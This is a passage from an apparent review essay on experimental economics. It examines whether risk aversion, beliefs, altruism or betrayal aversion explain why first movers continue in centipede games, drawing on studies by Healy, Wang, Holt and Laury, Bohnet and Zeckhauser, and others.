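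The game used the payoffs from McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move version, in pounds. Only one of the 60 games ended at the first node, and 18 continued to the end. The researchers sorted the participants' remarks into 32 motives and counted how often each motive accompanied each kind of move.

| Move | Most frequent motives, with number of remarks |
|---|---|
| Continuing at node 1 | Activity bias 6; cooperation 2; curiosity 2; hope 2 |
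| Continuing at the last node | Cooperation 7; habit 5; altruism 4; wish to complete the game 4 |
| Stopping at any node | Own payoff 21; learning from earlier rounds 10; frustration 9 |

Activity bias is a preference for doing something and keeping the game going over ending it. As one first mover put it, "I might as well GO and see what happens". Participants never mentioned risk or gambling when continuing at node 1, although they occasionally did at later nodes. Many found the early choice obvious and thought the first few payoffs were too small to matter. Social motives became important mainly towards the end, when continuing cost more and gave the partner more.

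The only immediate stop came from a first mover who had grown tired of his partner repeatedly stopping early and announced that he would now stop on the first move. Someone who saw only the choices might have thought this was the one rational move in the experiment, but it had nothing to do with caution or backward induction.

Players' reasoning is hard to infer from their moves alone. Two pairs continued to the end in almost every round, but for different reasons. In one pair, the second mover had worked out that stopping at node 6 would lead his partner to stop at node 5 in a later round, and so on back to the start. To prevent this, he gave up £6.40 at the last node in each of the first eight rounds. He took the larger amount in the last two, when his partner had little chance to retaliate. In the other pair, neither player reasoned about the other's next move in this way. The first mover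 continued because she was curious and saw no reason not to, and the second mover hoped that they would both make good money.

The recordings also show that players do not always use the word "risk" as economists do. One second mover stopped at node 6 and said that continuing was too much of a risk. But nobody moves after node 6, so the player was certain to get £12.80 by stopping and £6.40 by continuing. Loose usage may also affect the Marble Drop answers, where the coders had to decide what participants meant by risks and chances.

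Risk was so prominent in the Marble Drop answers and absent at the first node here partly because the stakes differed. A first mover in Leicester stood to lose 20 pence by continuing, while a Marble Drop participant stood to lose a marble worth €3.75 if the experimenters picked that game for payment. The methods also differed. The Marble Drop questionnaire asked for a reason at every node, including nodes where a player might have chosen without one, and the researchers then assigned risk labels to all the participants.

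In the Leicester study, only six people ever chose at node 1, and only three of them expressed activity bias at any point, so the evidence for the most frequent motive for the opening move comes from very few people. Some participants spoke fewer than 200 words and one spoke almost 1,500, which gives talkative people more weight in the counts. Partners stayed together for ten rounds, so players could also continue as an investment in later rounds, a motive that the Marble Drop instructions ruled out.

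### A controlled test of activity bias

If people continue because they enjoy taking part, they should have less reason to continue when they make only one decision. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence tested this in *Reasons for cooperating in repeated interactions* (2017), using a centipede game in which the gap between the two players' payoffs stayed constant. Twenty-four people took turns as usual. Another 24 chose in advance the node where they would stop, and a computer compared each person's plan with their partner's. Partners changed after every round, so nobody could build up goodwill with a particular person.

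Games ended at node 3.40 on average when people took turns and at node 3.47 when they planned ahead. Pulford and colleagues took this as evidence against activity bias as a major reason for continuing. The result counts against a large effect, but with only 12 pairs in each condition, it is compatible with a true difference of almost a whole node in either direction. The average stopping point is also a poor measure of behavior on the opening move, where Krockow and colleagues had noticed the bias.

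In a larger experiment with 186 participants, Pulford and colleagues compared four centipede games that differed in how the payoffs changed as play continued. Games ended earliest, at node 2.82 on average, when the combined payoff stayed the same. When it grew, the averages ranged from 4.02 to 5.80. The researchers suggested that players may continue because they want a large total for the pair, or because they reduce the game to a simple choice between a small certain payoff for stopping and a possible larger one for continuing. Both reasons are weaker when the total is constant.

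The simple contrast could also explain the Marble Drop answers. A participant who sees the game this way would naturally describe continuing as taking a chance on something better, without having estimated how likely the computer was to continue or decided how much risk was acceptable. The answer would then describe how the choice looked to the participant, and we could infer little from it about their beliefs about the computer or their risk attitude.

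### Simulated players who take risks

Some researchers have tried to work out the reasoning behind a move by building cognitive models, which are computer programs that simulate a person's mental steps and produce choices and often response times. Meijering, Taatgen and colleagues, in *Modeling inference of mental states*, built one that starts with a simple strategy, comparing the payoff from stopping now with the largest payoff available at any later point. The model becomes more complex only when this brings poor results, first by attributing the same strategy to the opponent and then, if necessary, by repeating the process.

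One of their example games shows how this affects the first move. Player 1 can stop at (3, 2). If Player 1 continues, Player 2 can stop at (4, 3) or let Player 1 choose between (2, 1) and (1, 4).

1. With the simple strategy, Player 1 compares 3 with the largest later payoff, 4, and continues.
2. If Player 1 attributes this strategy to Player 2, Player 2 should compare 3 with 4 and continue. Player 1 would then get at most 2, and so stops.
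3. If Player 1 thinks that Player 2 can foresee the last choice, Player 2 should expect Player 1 to take 2, which leaves Player 2 with only 1. Player 2 should therefore stop at (4, 3), and Player 1 continues.

So the least and the most sophisticated versions of Player 1 make the same first move, and only the intermediate one stops.

Meijering and colleagues based the model on an earlier experiment in which some participants trained on games that first-order reasoning could solve. These participants' accuracy rose almost to the maximum during training, dropped when harder games began, and then recovered. The model reproduces this pattern because it uses a simple strategy until that strategy stops working. Ghosh and colleagues report that many nine-year-olds' decisions fitted either using the simple strategy themselves or expecting the opponent to use it. Adults' decisions were closer to expecting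 the opponent to use the simple strategy or to second-order reasoning.

In the second Marble Drop experiment, a player using either of the two simpler versions would always continue, because the participant compares 2 marbles with 4, and the computer, if it uses the same strategy, compares 3 with 6. These versions cannot explain why people stopped more often in Games 1 and 2 than in Games 3 and 4. Second-order reasoning can explain the difference, because the participant has a selfish reason to deny the computer the 6 marbles only in Games 1 and 2. Only six participants gave second-order answers in the questionnaire, so some may have reasoned more deeply than they wrote, or at least sensed that the computer was less likely to continue in Games 1 and 2.

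Meijering and colleagues called their simple strategy "risk-taking", but it does not reflect an attitude to risk in the economist's sense, because it ignores probabilities. A player who follows it would continue even for a one-in-a-hundred chance of 4 marbles. Of Ghosh and Verbrugge's simulated players, the one whose response times resembled those of real participants used essentially the same rule and looked only at its own payoffs. A good fit for this rule is therefore evidence that some people never weighed the gamble, not that they liked it.

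*An Automated Method for Building Cognitive Models for Turn-Based Games* (Top, Verbrugge and Ghosh, 2018) describes a program that turns a strategy written in formal logic into a cognitive model. Top and colleagues used it to simulate backward induction, forward induction, and types of player who differ in risk attitude and theory of mind. They offered the simulated choices and response times for Marble Drop as predictions for future experiments. A player who likes the gamble and a player who is confident that the computer will continue make the same first move, so such models would need to predict different response times for the two to separate risk attitude from belief.

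## Measured preferences and beliefs in games between people

A more direct way to find out why people continue is to measure what they want and what they expect, then check whether the two together explain their moves. Healy did this with pairs of people playing six-node centipede games. He asked them how much they valued each possible outcome, how likely their opponent was to stop at each node, and how likely it was that their opponent was choosing rationally. For the questions about the opponent, he used belief elicitation, which means paying participants for accurate or truthful reports of what they expect others to do. He used a similar method for the questions about outcomes.

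### Putting numbers on outcomes and expectations

Experimenters measure utility by asking participants to compare an outcome with a gamble. In the training document reproduced in Healy's *Online Appendix to Accompany Epistemic Experiments*, the outcome is "you get $5, they get $10", and the gamble gives both people $20 with some probability and otherwise gives both nothing. Participants state the probability at which they find the two equally good. An answer of 40% means the outcome has a utility of 0.40, on a scale where nothing for both is 0 and $20 for both is 1. The computer then draws a probability at random, and the participant receives whichever option their answer implies they prefer at that probability. A false answer can therefore only get them something they like less.

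Like any utility, this number reflects both attitude to risk and concern for the other player. But risk aversion cannot explain why a participant would rate (11, 15) above (12, 9), because both outcomes are certain. It affects only the distances between the ratings, which are probably less reliable than the order because the training document also told participants to think of the number as a "score" from 0 to 100. Someone who took this literally could put the outcomes in the right order without thinking about the gamble.

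Each participant's ratings determine their belief threshold. If someone rates (12, 9) at 0.50, (11, 15) at 0.46 and (17, 14) at 0.66, the threshold is 0.04/0.20, or 0.20. Healy measures the temptation to continue as one minus the threshold, here 0.80, which is the share of possible beliefs, from 0 to 1, that make continuing the better choice. For someone who likes both later outcomes better than stopping now, continuing is better under every belief, so the measure is 1.

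Healy measured beliefs by asking participants to compare a bet on the opponent stopping at a given node with a lottery for the same prize. The chance of winning the lottery that makes the two equally attractive is the matching probability, which can depend on a participant's attitude to ambiguity but not on their attitude to risk. Healy subtracted this probability from 100% to get the probability of continuing. If a participant finds a bet on stopping as good as a 50% lottery and a bet on continuing as good as a 30% lottery, this method would record a 50% belief that the opponent will continue, although the participant may play as if the chance were 30%.

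To measure beliefs about rationality, he taught participants to calculate expected utility and had them bet on whether an opponent was "consistent". An opponent was consistent if their choice was the best one according to their own reported utilities and beliefs.

Everyone played four rounds against different opponents and answered these questions only in the last two. To check whether the questions changed behaviour, he repeated two of the games without them, with 44 and 40 new participants. The games ended at similar nodes with and without the questions (p = 0.78 and p = 0.61).

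### Three sets of payoffs

The three main games differed only in their payoffs, and each participant played only one of them. The low-risk game has the opening payoffs of (12, 9), (11, 15) and (17, 14). The amounts in the table are for the first mover at node 1.

| | Low-risk | High-risk | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 36 | 62 |
| Stop now; opponent stops next; opponent continues | $12; $11; $17 | $24; $22; $25 | $15; $1; $19 |
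| Belief threshold, linear utility | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Belief threshold, logarithmic utility | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Cost of giving the opponent $1 | $0.17 | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Game segments with altruistic preferences | 43.7% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Other players' median belief that the opponent will continue | 40% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Where final-round games ended | None in the first three nodes | Over two-thirds in the first two nodes | 68% at the first node, none after the third |

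A segment is three consecutive nodes. Healy counts a player who moves at the first node as altruistic in that segment if the player likes both the opponent stopping at the second node and stopping at the third node themselves at least as much as stopping at the first, and strictly prefers at least one of the two. The label applies only to that segment, and the same person may count as selfish when giving costs more. The median beliefs, which Healy gives in a set of slides, are for players who were not altruistic in this sense.

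The measured beliefs suggest that ordinary risk aversion made little difference to these choices. In the low-risk game, a player who puts the opponent's chance of continuing at 40% should continue, whether the player's utility is linear or logarithmic. In the other two games, players who put that chance at 20% or 17.5% should stop under either utility function.

The data behind this conclusion are incomplete at the first node. When a player ended the game, there was no later move by the opponent to check a forecast against, so Healy could not pay for accuracy and did not ask for a forecast. The 68% of first movers who stopped immediately in the winner-take-all game therefore reported no beliefs. They were probably at least as pessimistic as those who continued, which would have given them reason to stop whatever their attitude to risk, but the data cannot confirm this.

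The three games also do not separate the financial risk of continuing from the cost of altruism. In the first two, the threshold for a risk-neutral selfish player equals the price of giving the opponent a dollar, 17 cents in one and 67 cents in the other. Continuing therefore became a worse gamble and a more expensive way to give at the same time. First movers may have stopped more often because they disliked the gamble, no longer wanted to give, or expected less generosity from opponents.

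A constant-sum game in Healy's appendix comes closer to separating these. The two payoffs always added up to $32. The first mover could stop for $15, or continue and get $14 if the opponent stopped or $21 if the opponent continued. For the first mover, this is almost the same gamble as in the low-risk game, with a slightly lower threshold of 0.14. But each dollar given to the opponent now cost the first mover a dollar. The vast majority of first movers stopped immediately, and 55% did so even in the first of the five rounds.

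The first mover's own gamble was nearly the same in both games, so risk aversion cannot explain why nearly everyone continued in one and stopped in the other. In the game where they stopped, first movers must have been less willing to give or more doubtful that the opponent would continue. The few who continued in the final round estimated, on average, a 37% chance that the opponent would continue, which was high enough to justify their choice.

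However, first movers could have such doubts without considering altruism. The second mover in the constant-sum game could take a sure $18 or gamble on $11 or $24, and the gamble matched the sure amount on average only if the chance of getting $24 was at least 0.54. In the low-risk game, the threshold was only 0.17. A first mover could therefore expect a purely selfish opponent to continue in the low-risk game and stop in the constant-sum game.

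### Do selfish players expect altruists?

In Healy's explanation of the low-risk game, many people are altruists who prefer to continue. Selfish players know this, so they continue early on, expecting an altruist to continue in return, and stop near the end.

There is good evidence that some players were altruists. Players with altruistic preferences continued in 89.7% of the 117 cases where they had to move. Even a few altruists could give selfish players a reason to continue. Suppose a selfish first mover thinks that some opponents are altruists who always continue and that the rest stop at once. Continuing to the end then brings $27 against an altruist and $11 against anyone else, compared with $12 for stopping. A first mover with linear utility needs only 6% of opponents to be altruists, and one with logarithmic utility needs 10%. In this game, 29.6% of participants reported utilities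 that made it best to continue at every node, whatever the opponent did. In the high-risk and winner-take-all games, a risk-neutral first mover would need 40% and 54% of opponents to be altruists, but only 4.2% and 8.9% of participants reported such utilities.

But the 43.7% figure for the low-risk game may overstate how many people would give up $1 for the opponent to get $6. The last node offers the same trade, and only 15% of players there had altruistic preferences. Part of the gap comes from the definition, which counts some indifferent people at the earlier nodes but none at the last. Even with indifferent people included, though, the share in the final round was only 26%, since 3 of the 27 last movers strictly preferred to give and another 4 were indifferent. Participants entered their ratings below each outcome in a picture of the game, so a rating for an early outcome may have reflected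 how they felt about ending the game there as well as the money.

If altruists make up 43.7% of cases and continue 89.7% of the time, they alone should produce a continuation rate of 39.2%. Of the non-altruistic players, 54.8% thought their opponent was more likely than that to continue. Healy concludes that the non-altruistic players' beliefs were reasonably accurate.

The 39.2% figure, however, excludes selfish players who also continue. In the final round of the low-risk game, all second movers continued at node 2. The median belief of 40% was pessimistic compared with actual play at the early nodes, but it still justified continuing because the threshold was so low. Participants had also seen two earlier games before they reported their beliefs, so they could have expected the opponent to continue because previous opponents had, without any theory about why.

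Most participants guessed that their opponent's utilities were like their own. Selfish players guessed that the opponent was selfish in 78% of segments, and altruists guessed that the opponent was altruistic in 67%. These guesses do not refute the explanation, because Healy asked only for the single best guess. A selfish player who thinks that 60% of opponents are selfish and 40% are altruists should still guess selfish utilities, so his data do not measure how much probability selfish players gave to altruism.

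He therefore tried an indirect test at node 5, where Player 1 predicts Player 2's final choice. Only an altruist or someone making a mistake would continue at the last node. If Player 1 expects mistakes, a stronger belief that Player 2 will continue should go with a weaker belief that Player 2 is rational. If Player 1 expects altruism, both beliefs can rise together, because continuing is rational for an altruist.

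The correlation was 0.41 but not statistically significant (p = 0.11). These two figures imply only about 16 observations, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.75. A similar test with Player 2 at node 4 gave a correlation of 0.21 (p = 0.21). A positive correlation could also arise if some people gave higher probabilities than others to everything favourable about their opponents. Healy describes the support for a belief in altruism as present but not strong.

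First movers may not have been thinking about altruists. If selfish second movers also believe there is a 40% chance that the opponent will continue, they should continue at node 2. A first mover who understands this can expect nearly all second movers to continue, selfish or not. Altruists would still matter near the end of the game, where selfish players have no reason to continue except the chance that their opponent is an altruist, but a player deciding at node 1 need not look that far ahead. García-Pola and co-authors, who varied the payoffs but inferred motives from choices alone, found that theories based on social preferences explained little of the behaviour.

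Healy also asked players what they thought their opponent expected them to do. Testing the reputation argument, in which selfish players imitate altruists, would require this kind of evidence, but he does not use it in his account of the centipede games.

### Moves that contradict the reports

Participants often chose a plan that did not have the highest expected utility according to their own answers, which suggests that the measurements did not capture everything that matters. The share of such plans was 42% in the low-risk game, 51% in the high-risk game and 52% in the winner-take-all game. Among non-altruists in the low-risk game, whose behaviour the explanation is about, it was 54%.

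Participants seemed to do better on single moves in the low-risk game, making the optimal choice within a three-node segment 83.8% of the time. But continuing was the best choice for most utilities and beliefs. Participants continued in 244 of the 266 decisions, and 211 of those choices were optimal. The overall rate implies that 12 of the 22 decisions to stop were also optimal. Someone who always continued would have been right in about 221 cases, or 83%, almost as often as the participants were.

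The winner-take-all game is a harder test, since a player should continue only with a high belief. Only 8 of the 36 decisions to continue in that game were optimal. Of the 36, 24 came at the first node, so first movers continued at least 16 times when their own reports implied they should stop. Some may have been planning further ahead than a three-node segment allows, but there were also many failures in the test of whole plans.

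Healy suspects that a small, fixed share of participants answer and choose carelessly, and that they are more noticeable in games where few others continue. He estimated this noise using a simpler game in which both players always receive the same payoff. In that game, about 5% of participants reported utilities that did not fit a preference for more money, and 3% made choices that contradicted their own reports. If the centipede games had similar noise, many of the roughly 9% of segments with altruistic preferences in the high-risk and winner-take-all games could be errors. In the winner-take-all game, players with such preferences continued in only 2 of 12 cases.

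Carelessness does not seem to fully explain these choices, though. In another simultaneous game, one player could choose between an option that paid $5 or $10 and one that paid $15 if the opponent chose sensibly and $1 otherwise. All 67 selfish players in this position were confident enough in the opponent that the second option was better by their own utilities, but 14 chose the first. When a new group could see the opponent's move before choosing, 28 of 30 took the $15. People may therefore be more cautious when they depend on another person than their measured risk aversion and beliefs imply. Healy suggests that the cause is a kind of loss aversion that appears only when the opponent's move is uncertain.

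In his prisoners' dilemma, the departures went the other way. Of the 45 people who cooperated, 21 did so even though, by their own reports, defecting was the better choice. He thinks they valued the act of cooperating itself. His method cannot detect this because it measures how much people value outcomes, regardless of how they came about. For the same reason, a first mover who continues because stopping feels unfriendly would appear irrational in his data.

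### Keeping the belief threshold fixed

*Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Wang, 2015) compared two games in which the total money differed but the risk-neutral belief thresholds were the same. 120 students at the University of Pittsburgh, half in each game, played 15 rounds against changing opponents and chose their plans in advance.

In the growing-total game, Player 1 can stop at (20, 10), Player 2 can then stop at (10, 40), and Player 1 finally chooses between stopping at (40, 30) and continuing to (25, 45). Payoffs are in points, and each point earned in one randomly chosen round is worth 40 cents. Player 1 should continue at the first node if the chance of Player 2 continuing is above 1/3, and Player 2 should continue if the chance of Player 1 continuing again is above 2/3. In the other game, the total is always 50 points, divided so that both thresholds stay the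 same.

More first movers continued when the total grew (p = 0.058), and more of them predicted that the opponent would continue too (p = 0.059). Second movers also continued more often (p = 0.037). Continuing was an equally attractive gamble for a risk-neutral selfish player in both games, so the growing total must have changed beliefs, the desire to help, or both. The predictions suggest that beliefs changed, but helping also required less sacrifice. In the growing-total game, a first mover who continues loses 10 points and gives the opponent 30 if the opponent then stops, while in the constant-total game the first mover loses a point for every point the opponent gains.

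First movers' choices matched their predictions less often in the growing-total game (p = 0.021). Wang explains this with a model in which some players care about the total and so continue no matter what they expect the other player to do.

The way the study measured beliefs offers another explanation. First movers predicted only whether Player 2 had continued or stopped, not how likely each was, and earned 5 points if they were right. A first mover who thinks there is a 40% chance that Player 2 continued should predict a stop, but should also continue if risk neutral, because 40% is above the threshold of 1/3. Wang counts this combination as irrational, which would be correct if first movers had logarithmic utility, because the threshold would then be exactly 1/2. So the same answers look more or less rational depending on how risk averse the first movers were, which the study did not measure.

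Second movers had the more demanding task of giving a percentage for each combination of Player 1's plan and Player 1's prediction about Player 2. These percentages measure a higher-order belief, which is a belief about what someone else believes. For example, a second mover might think there is a 70% chance that Player 1 stopped at once and expected Player 2 to stop. In the constant-total game, second movers were somewhat more likely to be certain that Player 1 was rational, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

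The payment rule may also have made certainty look rarer than it was. It penalised answers by the square of their distance from the truth, so a risk-averse person who is nearly certain would do better to report a less extreme belief, which reduces the possible loss. Wang acknowledges that the rule assumes risk neutrality, and chose it because it was easier to explain than a lottery method like Healy's.

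If the first mover continued, second movers revised their percentages. In both games, few then believed that the first mover was both rational and expecting the second mover to be rational. Healy's evidence on how a surprising move changes belief in the first mover's rationality is mixed and comes from very few cases. In three cases in the winner-take-all game, the second mover had thought the first mover was likely to be rational and likely to stop. After the first mover continued, the second mover's belief in the first mover's rationality stayed the same or rose, by up to 20 percentage points. In three similar cases in the high-risk game, this belief fell by 10 points in one, fell by 5 points in another and stayed the same in the third. Healy could record revised beliefs only from second movers who then continued themselves, so his data leave out anyone who took the surprising move as a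 reason to stop.

Gonçalves and colleagues studied reactions to surprising moves in an experiment where participants did not have to consider an opponent's strategy. People first chose between two pairs of sums of money, then picked a sum from the chosen pair. Those who made the mistake of choosing the pair with the lower maximum were more than 10 percentage points more likely to take the smaller sum afterwards. Other participants, paid to predict these choices, expected a difference but used only about a ninth of the information in the first mistake. More than one in eight of these predictors always gave a first mistake zero probability, and they did not expect someone who had made one to make another. A second mover who reasons this way would treat a surprising opening move as a slip and expect sensible play from then on.

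### A fair ending and the opening move

Saponara and colleagues measured preferences before the game but did not ask about beliefs. Their 326 online participants made six choices about dividing money with another person. These choices give a social value orientation score, which is higher when a person puts more weight on the other's payoff.

Participants then played a six-node game in which the player who stopped took three-quarters of a growing pot. The first mover could stop immediately and get 30 pence. A first mover who continued got 20 pence if the opponent then stopped, or 90 pence if the opponent continued and the first mover stopped at the next turn. Continuing is the better choice if the probability that the opponent continues is above 0.14 with linear utility, or 0.27 with logarithmic utility. Each pair played one of two versions, which differed only if nobody stopped. In that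 case, both players got nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other.

The equal split made a large difference late in the game but not at the start. According to the researchers' statistical model, it raised the chance of reaching the final outcome from 0.6% to 24.8%. The chance of ending at the first node was 19.8% without the split and 21.8% with it, a difference well within the margin of error (−7 to 11 percentage points). The prospect of a fair outcome five moves later apparently did not make first movers more willing to take the immediate gamble.

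Games tended to last longer when either player had a more prosocial score. One of the clearest differences was at the second mover's first decision, where 36% of games ended if neither player was prosocial and about 20% ended if at least one was. Concern for others may therefore affect the second mover's opening choice more than the first mover's.

The researchers also fitted an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through imitation. In the best fit, players gave the opponent's payoff a weight of 0.1 in the version that ended with nothing and 0.4 in the version with the equal split. One group is unlikely to have cared four times as much about others, since both came from the same recruitment platform and met the same entry criteria. The model has no term for a dislike of unequal outcomes or for the players' expectations, so the higher weight may reflect either of these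 instead.

Immediate stopping fell from 30% to 15% between the two rounds of the equal-split version, and this change is easier to connect to beliefs. Roles were fixed, so the same first movers made both decisions, and stable differences in their generosity cannot explain the fall. By the second round, many of them had seen an opponent continue. Only asking them about their beliefs before each round could have confirmed that they became more optimistic.

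## Whether separately measured risk aversion predicts the first move

If risk aversion makes first movers stop, people who avoid gambles in other settings should stop more often than people who accept them. Testing this requires a measure of risk aversion that doesn't come from the game. Marble Drop participants who describe themselves as risk-takers may only be describing how they played, and estimating risk aversion from moves in a game requires assumptions about players' beliefs. Economists therefore often measure it with a list of lottery choices that Holt and Laury (2002) introduced in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*.

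### Ten choices between lotteries

Each row of the list offers a choice between lottery A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier lottery B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the higher prize is the same for both lotteries and rises by 10 percentage points per row, from 10% in row 1 to 100% in row 10. The experimenter picks one row at random and pays participants according to their choice in that row. Most people choose A in the early rows and then switch to B, and the number of times they choose A measures their risk aversion.

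The table gives each lottery's average payoff and the sure amount that someone with a relative risk aversion (*r*) of 0.5 would find equally attractive. Rows 5 and 7 show how the list separates people by their risk aversion.

| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 5 (50% chance of the higher prize): average payoff | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| Row 5: equally attractive sure amount at *r* = 0.5 | $1.79 | $1.30 |
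| Row 7 (70% chance of the higher prize): average payoff | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| Row 7: equally attractive sure amount at *r* = 0.5 | $1.88 | $2.16 |

A risk-neutral person chooses B in rows 5 and 7, while someone with an *r* of 0.5 chooses A in row 5 and B in row 7. Over the whole list, the risk-neutral person makes four safe choices, the person with an *r* of 0.5 makes six, and someone with logarithmic utility makes eight. Each count corresponds to a range of *r* values, so six safe choices, for example, imply an *r* between 0.41 and 0.68.

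In *Inequity and risk aversion in sequential public good games*, Teyssier (2012) gave the list to 118 students in Lyon. About half made five or six safe choices and only 7% made eight or more, so logarithmic utility describes an unusually cautious person. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move centipede game, a risk-neutral player and a typical participant with the same belief about the opponent would make different first moves only if that belief was between 0.14 and 0.23. Even a perfect measure of risk aversion might therefore predict few first moves.

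### Different measures of the same person

The list is far from a perfect measure, partly because the results depend on the size of the prizes. When Holt and Laury multiplied the real prizes by 20, 84 of 150 participants became more risk averse and 20 became less so. In their later experiment, the same increase raised the average number of safe choices from 6.1 to 7.1. Hypothetical prizes of that size had no such effect.

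Holt and Laury's results suggest that relative risk aversion rises with the stakes, which could help explain why first movers stopped about twice as often when McKelvey and Palfrey quadrupled the payoffs.

The design of the list matters too. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found that people tend to switch to the riskier lottery earlier when the experimenter removes the later rows. Measuring risk aversion through prices can give even more confusing results. Holt and Laury cite an experiment in which people seemed to like risk when selling a lottery they owned, because they asked a high price, but seemed to dislike it when buying one, because they offered little.

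Questionnaires are a common alternative to lotteries. *Measuring Individual Risk Attitudes in the Lab* compared the Holt and Laury list with a questionnaire by giving both to the same people twice, a year apart. The two measures were uncorrelated both times, and only the questionnaire gave stable results over the year. If a lottery list fails to predict a person's first move, that may be because it doesn't reliably measure that person's attitude to risk.

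### Contributing before the other player

After the lottery list and two tasks about sharing money, the students in Teyssier's experiment played a public-good game. Each player had 10 points. The first mover could contribute any whole number of them, and the second mover then either matched the contribution or gave nothing. Every point contributed paid 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 points and the other player gained 0.8.

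A first mover who contributed all 10 points ended up with 16 if the second mover matched the contribution and 8 if not. A first mover who contributed nothing kept 10. This is the same kind of gamble as the first move of a centipede game. A risk-neutral player does better by contributing everything if they think the probability of a match is above 0.25, and a player with logarithmic utility does better if they think it is above 0.32.

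But first movers could also contribute only some of their points. Suppose a selfish first mover believes there is a 35% chance that the second mover will match the contribution. The best contribution is all 10 points for a risk-neutral first mover and 7 for one with logarithmic utility. If the choice were all or nothing, both types of first mover would contribute everything. This game can therefore reveal differences in risk aversion that a choice between stopping and continuing would hide.

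The students contributed 6 points on average, and each additional safe choice on the lottery list was associated with a contribution about 1.0 point lower (standard error 0.5). This estimate is for what students would have contributed without the limits of 0 and 10. Nearly half of them were at one of those limits, so the effect on actual contributions was smaller. The evidence is fairly weak, because the statistical model as a whole was not significant before Teyssier added beliefs to it.

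The estimate fell from 1.0 to 0.7 points (standard error 0.4) after controlling for beliefs and a measure of how much students disliked earning more than the other player. Some of the original relationship may have arisen because risk-averse students were more pessimistic, but a drop this size could easily be due to chance.

The belief measure was only a rough substitute for what a first mover needs to know, which is how likely the second mover is to match. Teyssier asked students what amount they thought the other student had chosen, and waited until they had contributed so that the question would not influence their contributions. Students may also have assumed that the other person had done the same as they had. The remaining 0.7 points could therefore still include some effect of beliefs.

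The second mover faces no uncertainty, because the first mover has already contributed and nobody moves afterwards. (Player 2 in a centipede game usually has to guess what Player 1 will do next.) All the students made decisions in both roles, and the more risk-averse were no less likely to match as second movers. Dislike of earning more than the other player did predict matching.

This comparison helps rule out the possibility that risk-averse students were less cooperative in general, because they should then have matched less often too. It does not rule out pessimism, which would lower only first movers' contributions.

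### Whether a person is like a lottery

Lottery choices may predict first moves poorly if people dislike depending on another person more than depending on chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested this in *Trust, risk and betrayal*. They asked first movers in their trust game how likely a payoff of $15, rather than $8, would have to be for them to give up a sure $10.

| What decided the outcome | First movers | Average minimum | Median minimum |
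|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw that affected only the first mover | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| A random draw that also affected another person's payoff | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The other person's choice | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

With a random draw, the median answers were close to the risk-neutral threshold of 0.29. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the median of 0.50 when another person decided, because that median would require an *r* of about 3. The highest category on the Holt and Laury list begins at an *r* of 1.37, and only 3% of Teyssier's students were in it.

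Bohnet and Zeckhauser proposed that first movers dislike being betrayed. For this dislike to raise a risk-neutral first mover's threshold to 0.50, a betrayal would have to feel as bad as losing another $3, since (2 + 3)/(7 + 3) = 0.50. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledged that people might instead dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character, or profiting from someone's kindness. Li and colleagues argued that ambiguity aversion is another possibility.

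The difference between people and chance extends beyond American students. *Betrayal aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States generally required a higher probability of a good outcome before taking a risk when another person determined the result than when chance did. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

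A betrayal cost could matter much more than risk aversion in a centipede game. In Healy's low-risk game, a cost of $3 would raise the risk-neutral threshold from 0.17 to 0.44, while logarithmic utility raises it only to 0.20. The median non-altruistic player there put the opponent's chance of continuing at 40%, so a cost that large should have made many non-altruistic players stop early. But in the final round nobody stopped at the first three nodes. Players may not see an opponent's stopping as betrayal, or the cost may be smaller when they lose only $1.

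### Investing with a person or a computer

Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, compared how well the lottery list predicts investments when a person determines the return and when a computer does. They gave 204 students in Mannheim 10 units of money each, let them invest any amount, and tripled what they invested. For 96 investors, another student received the tripled amount and decided how much to return. For the other 108, a computer drew the returned share from the results of an earlier experiment, and the investors saw how often each result had occurred.

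The researchers sorted investors into three groups by their lottery choices. The table combines the versions of each game and shows how many investors put in at least four units.

| Lottery choices | Person decided the return | Computer decided the return |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 23 of 38 (61%) | 20 of 33 (61%) |
| Risk-neutral | 25 of 35 (71%) | 33 of 49 (67%) |
| Risk-seeking | 16 of 23 (70%) | 24 of 26 (92%) |

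Houser and colleagues found that risk-seeking investors invested more than others when the partner was a computer, a statistically significant difference. When the partner was a person, they found no systematic relationship between lottery choices and investments. They concluded that people's decisions to trust someone are not closely tied to their attitudes to risk.

That conclusion rests on fairly little data. The contrast between the two columns comes almost entirely from 49 risk-seeking investors. The lottery measure had no simple correlation with the amount invested in either game, and a relationship appeared only after the researchers formed the three groups.

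Lottery choices also did not predict whether people invested anything, even with the computer. This decision is the most similar to choosing between stopping and continuing, but only 21 investors put in nothing, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Beliefs could also explain why risk aversion was more weakly related to investment with a person than with the computer. Investors knew the odds they faced with the computer, but with a person they had to form their own expectations. If these varied a lot, they could easily have hidden the effect of risk aversion. Investors more often invested nothing or everything with a person, as we would expect if some were confident and others suspicious. Houser and colleagues did not measure beliefs, so they could not test this explanation.

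The results do not suggest a strong fear of betrayal. In one version of the game with a person, investors saw the same information about past returns as those who played against the computer. They invested 5.5 units on average, compared with 5.2 and 5.0 in the two computer versions.

Other trust experiments have found little connection between trust and lottery choices. Eckel and Wilson (2004) looked for a correlation between risk attitudes and decisions to trust. According to Houser and colleagues, the lottery list in that experiment predicted neither trust nor choices in a similar gamble without a partner. We can therefore learn little about trust from the null result. Bohnet and Zeckhauser report that a questionnaire about sensation seeking did predict trust in the same experiment. *Is it All Connected?* reports that behaviour in a trust game was unrelated to attitudes to risk or uncertainty.

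### Direct evidence from centipede games

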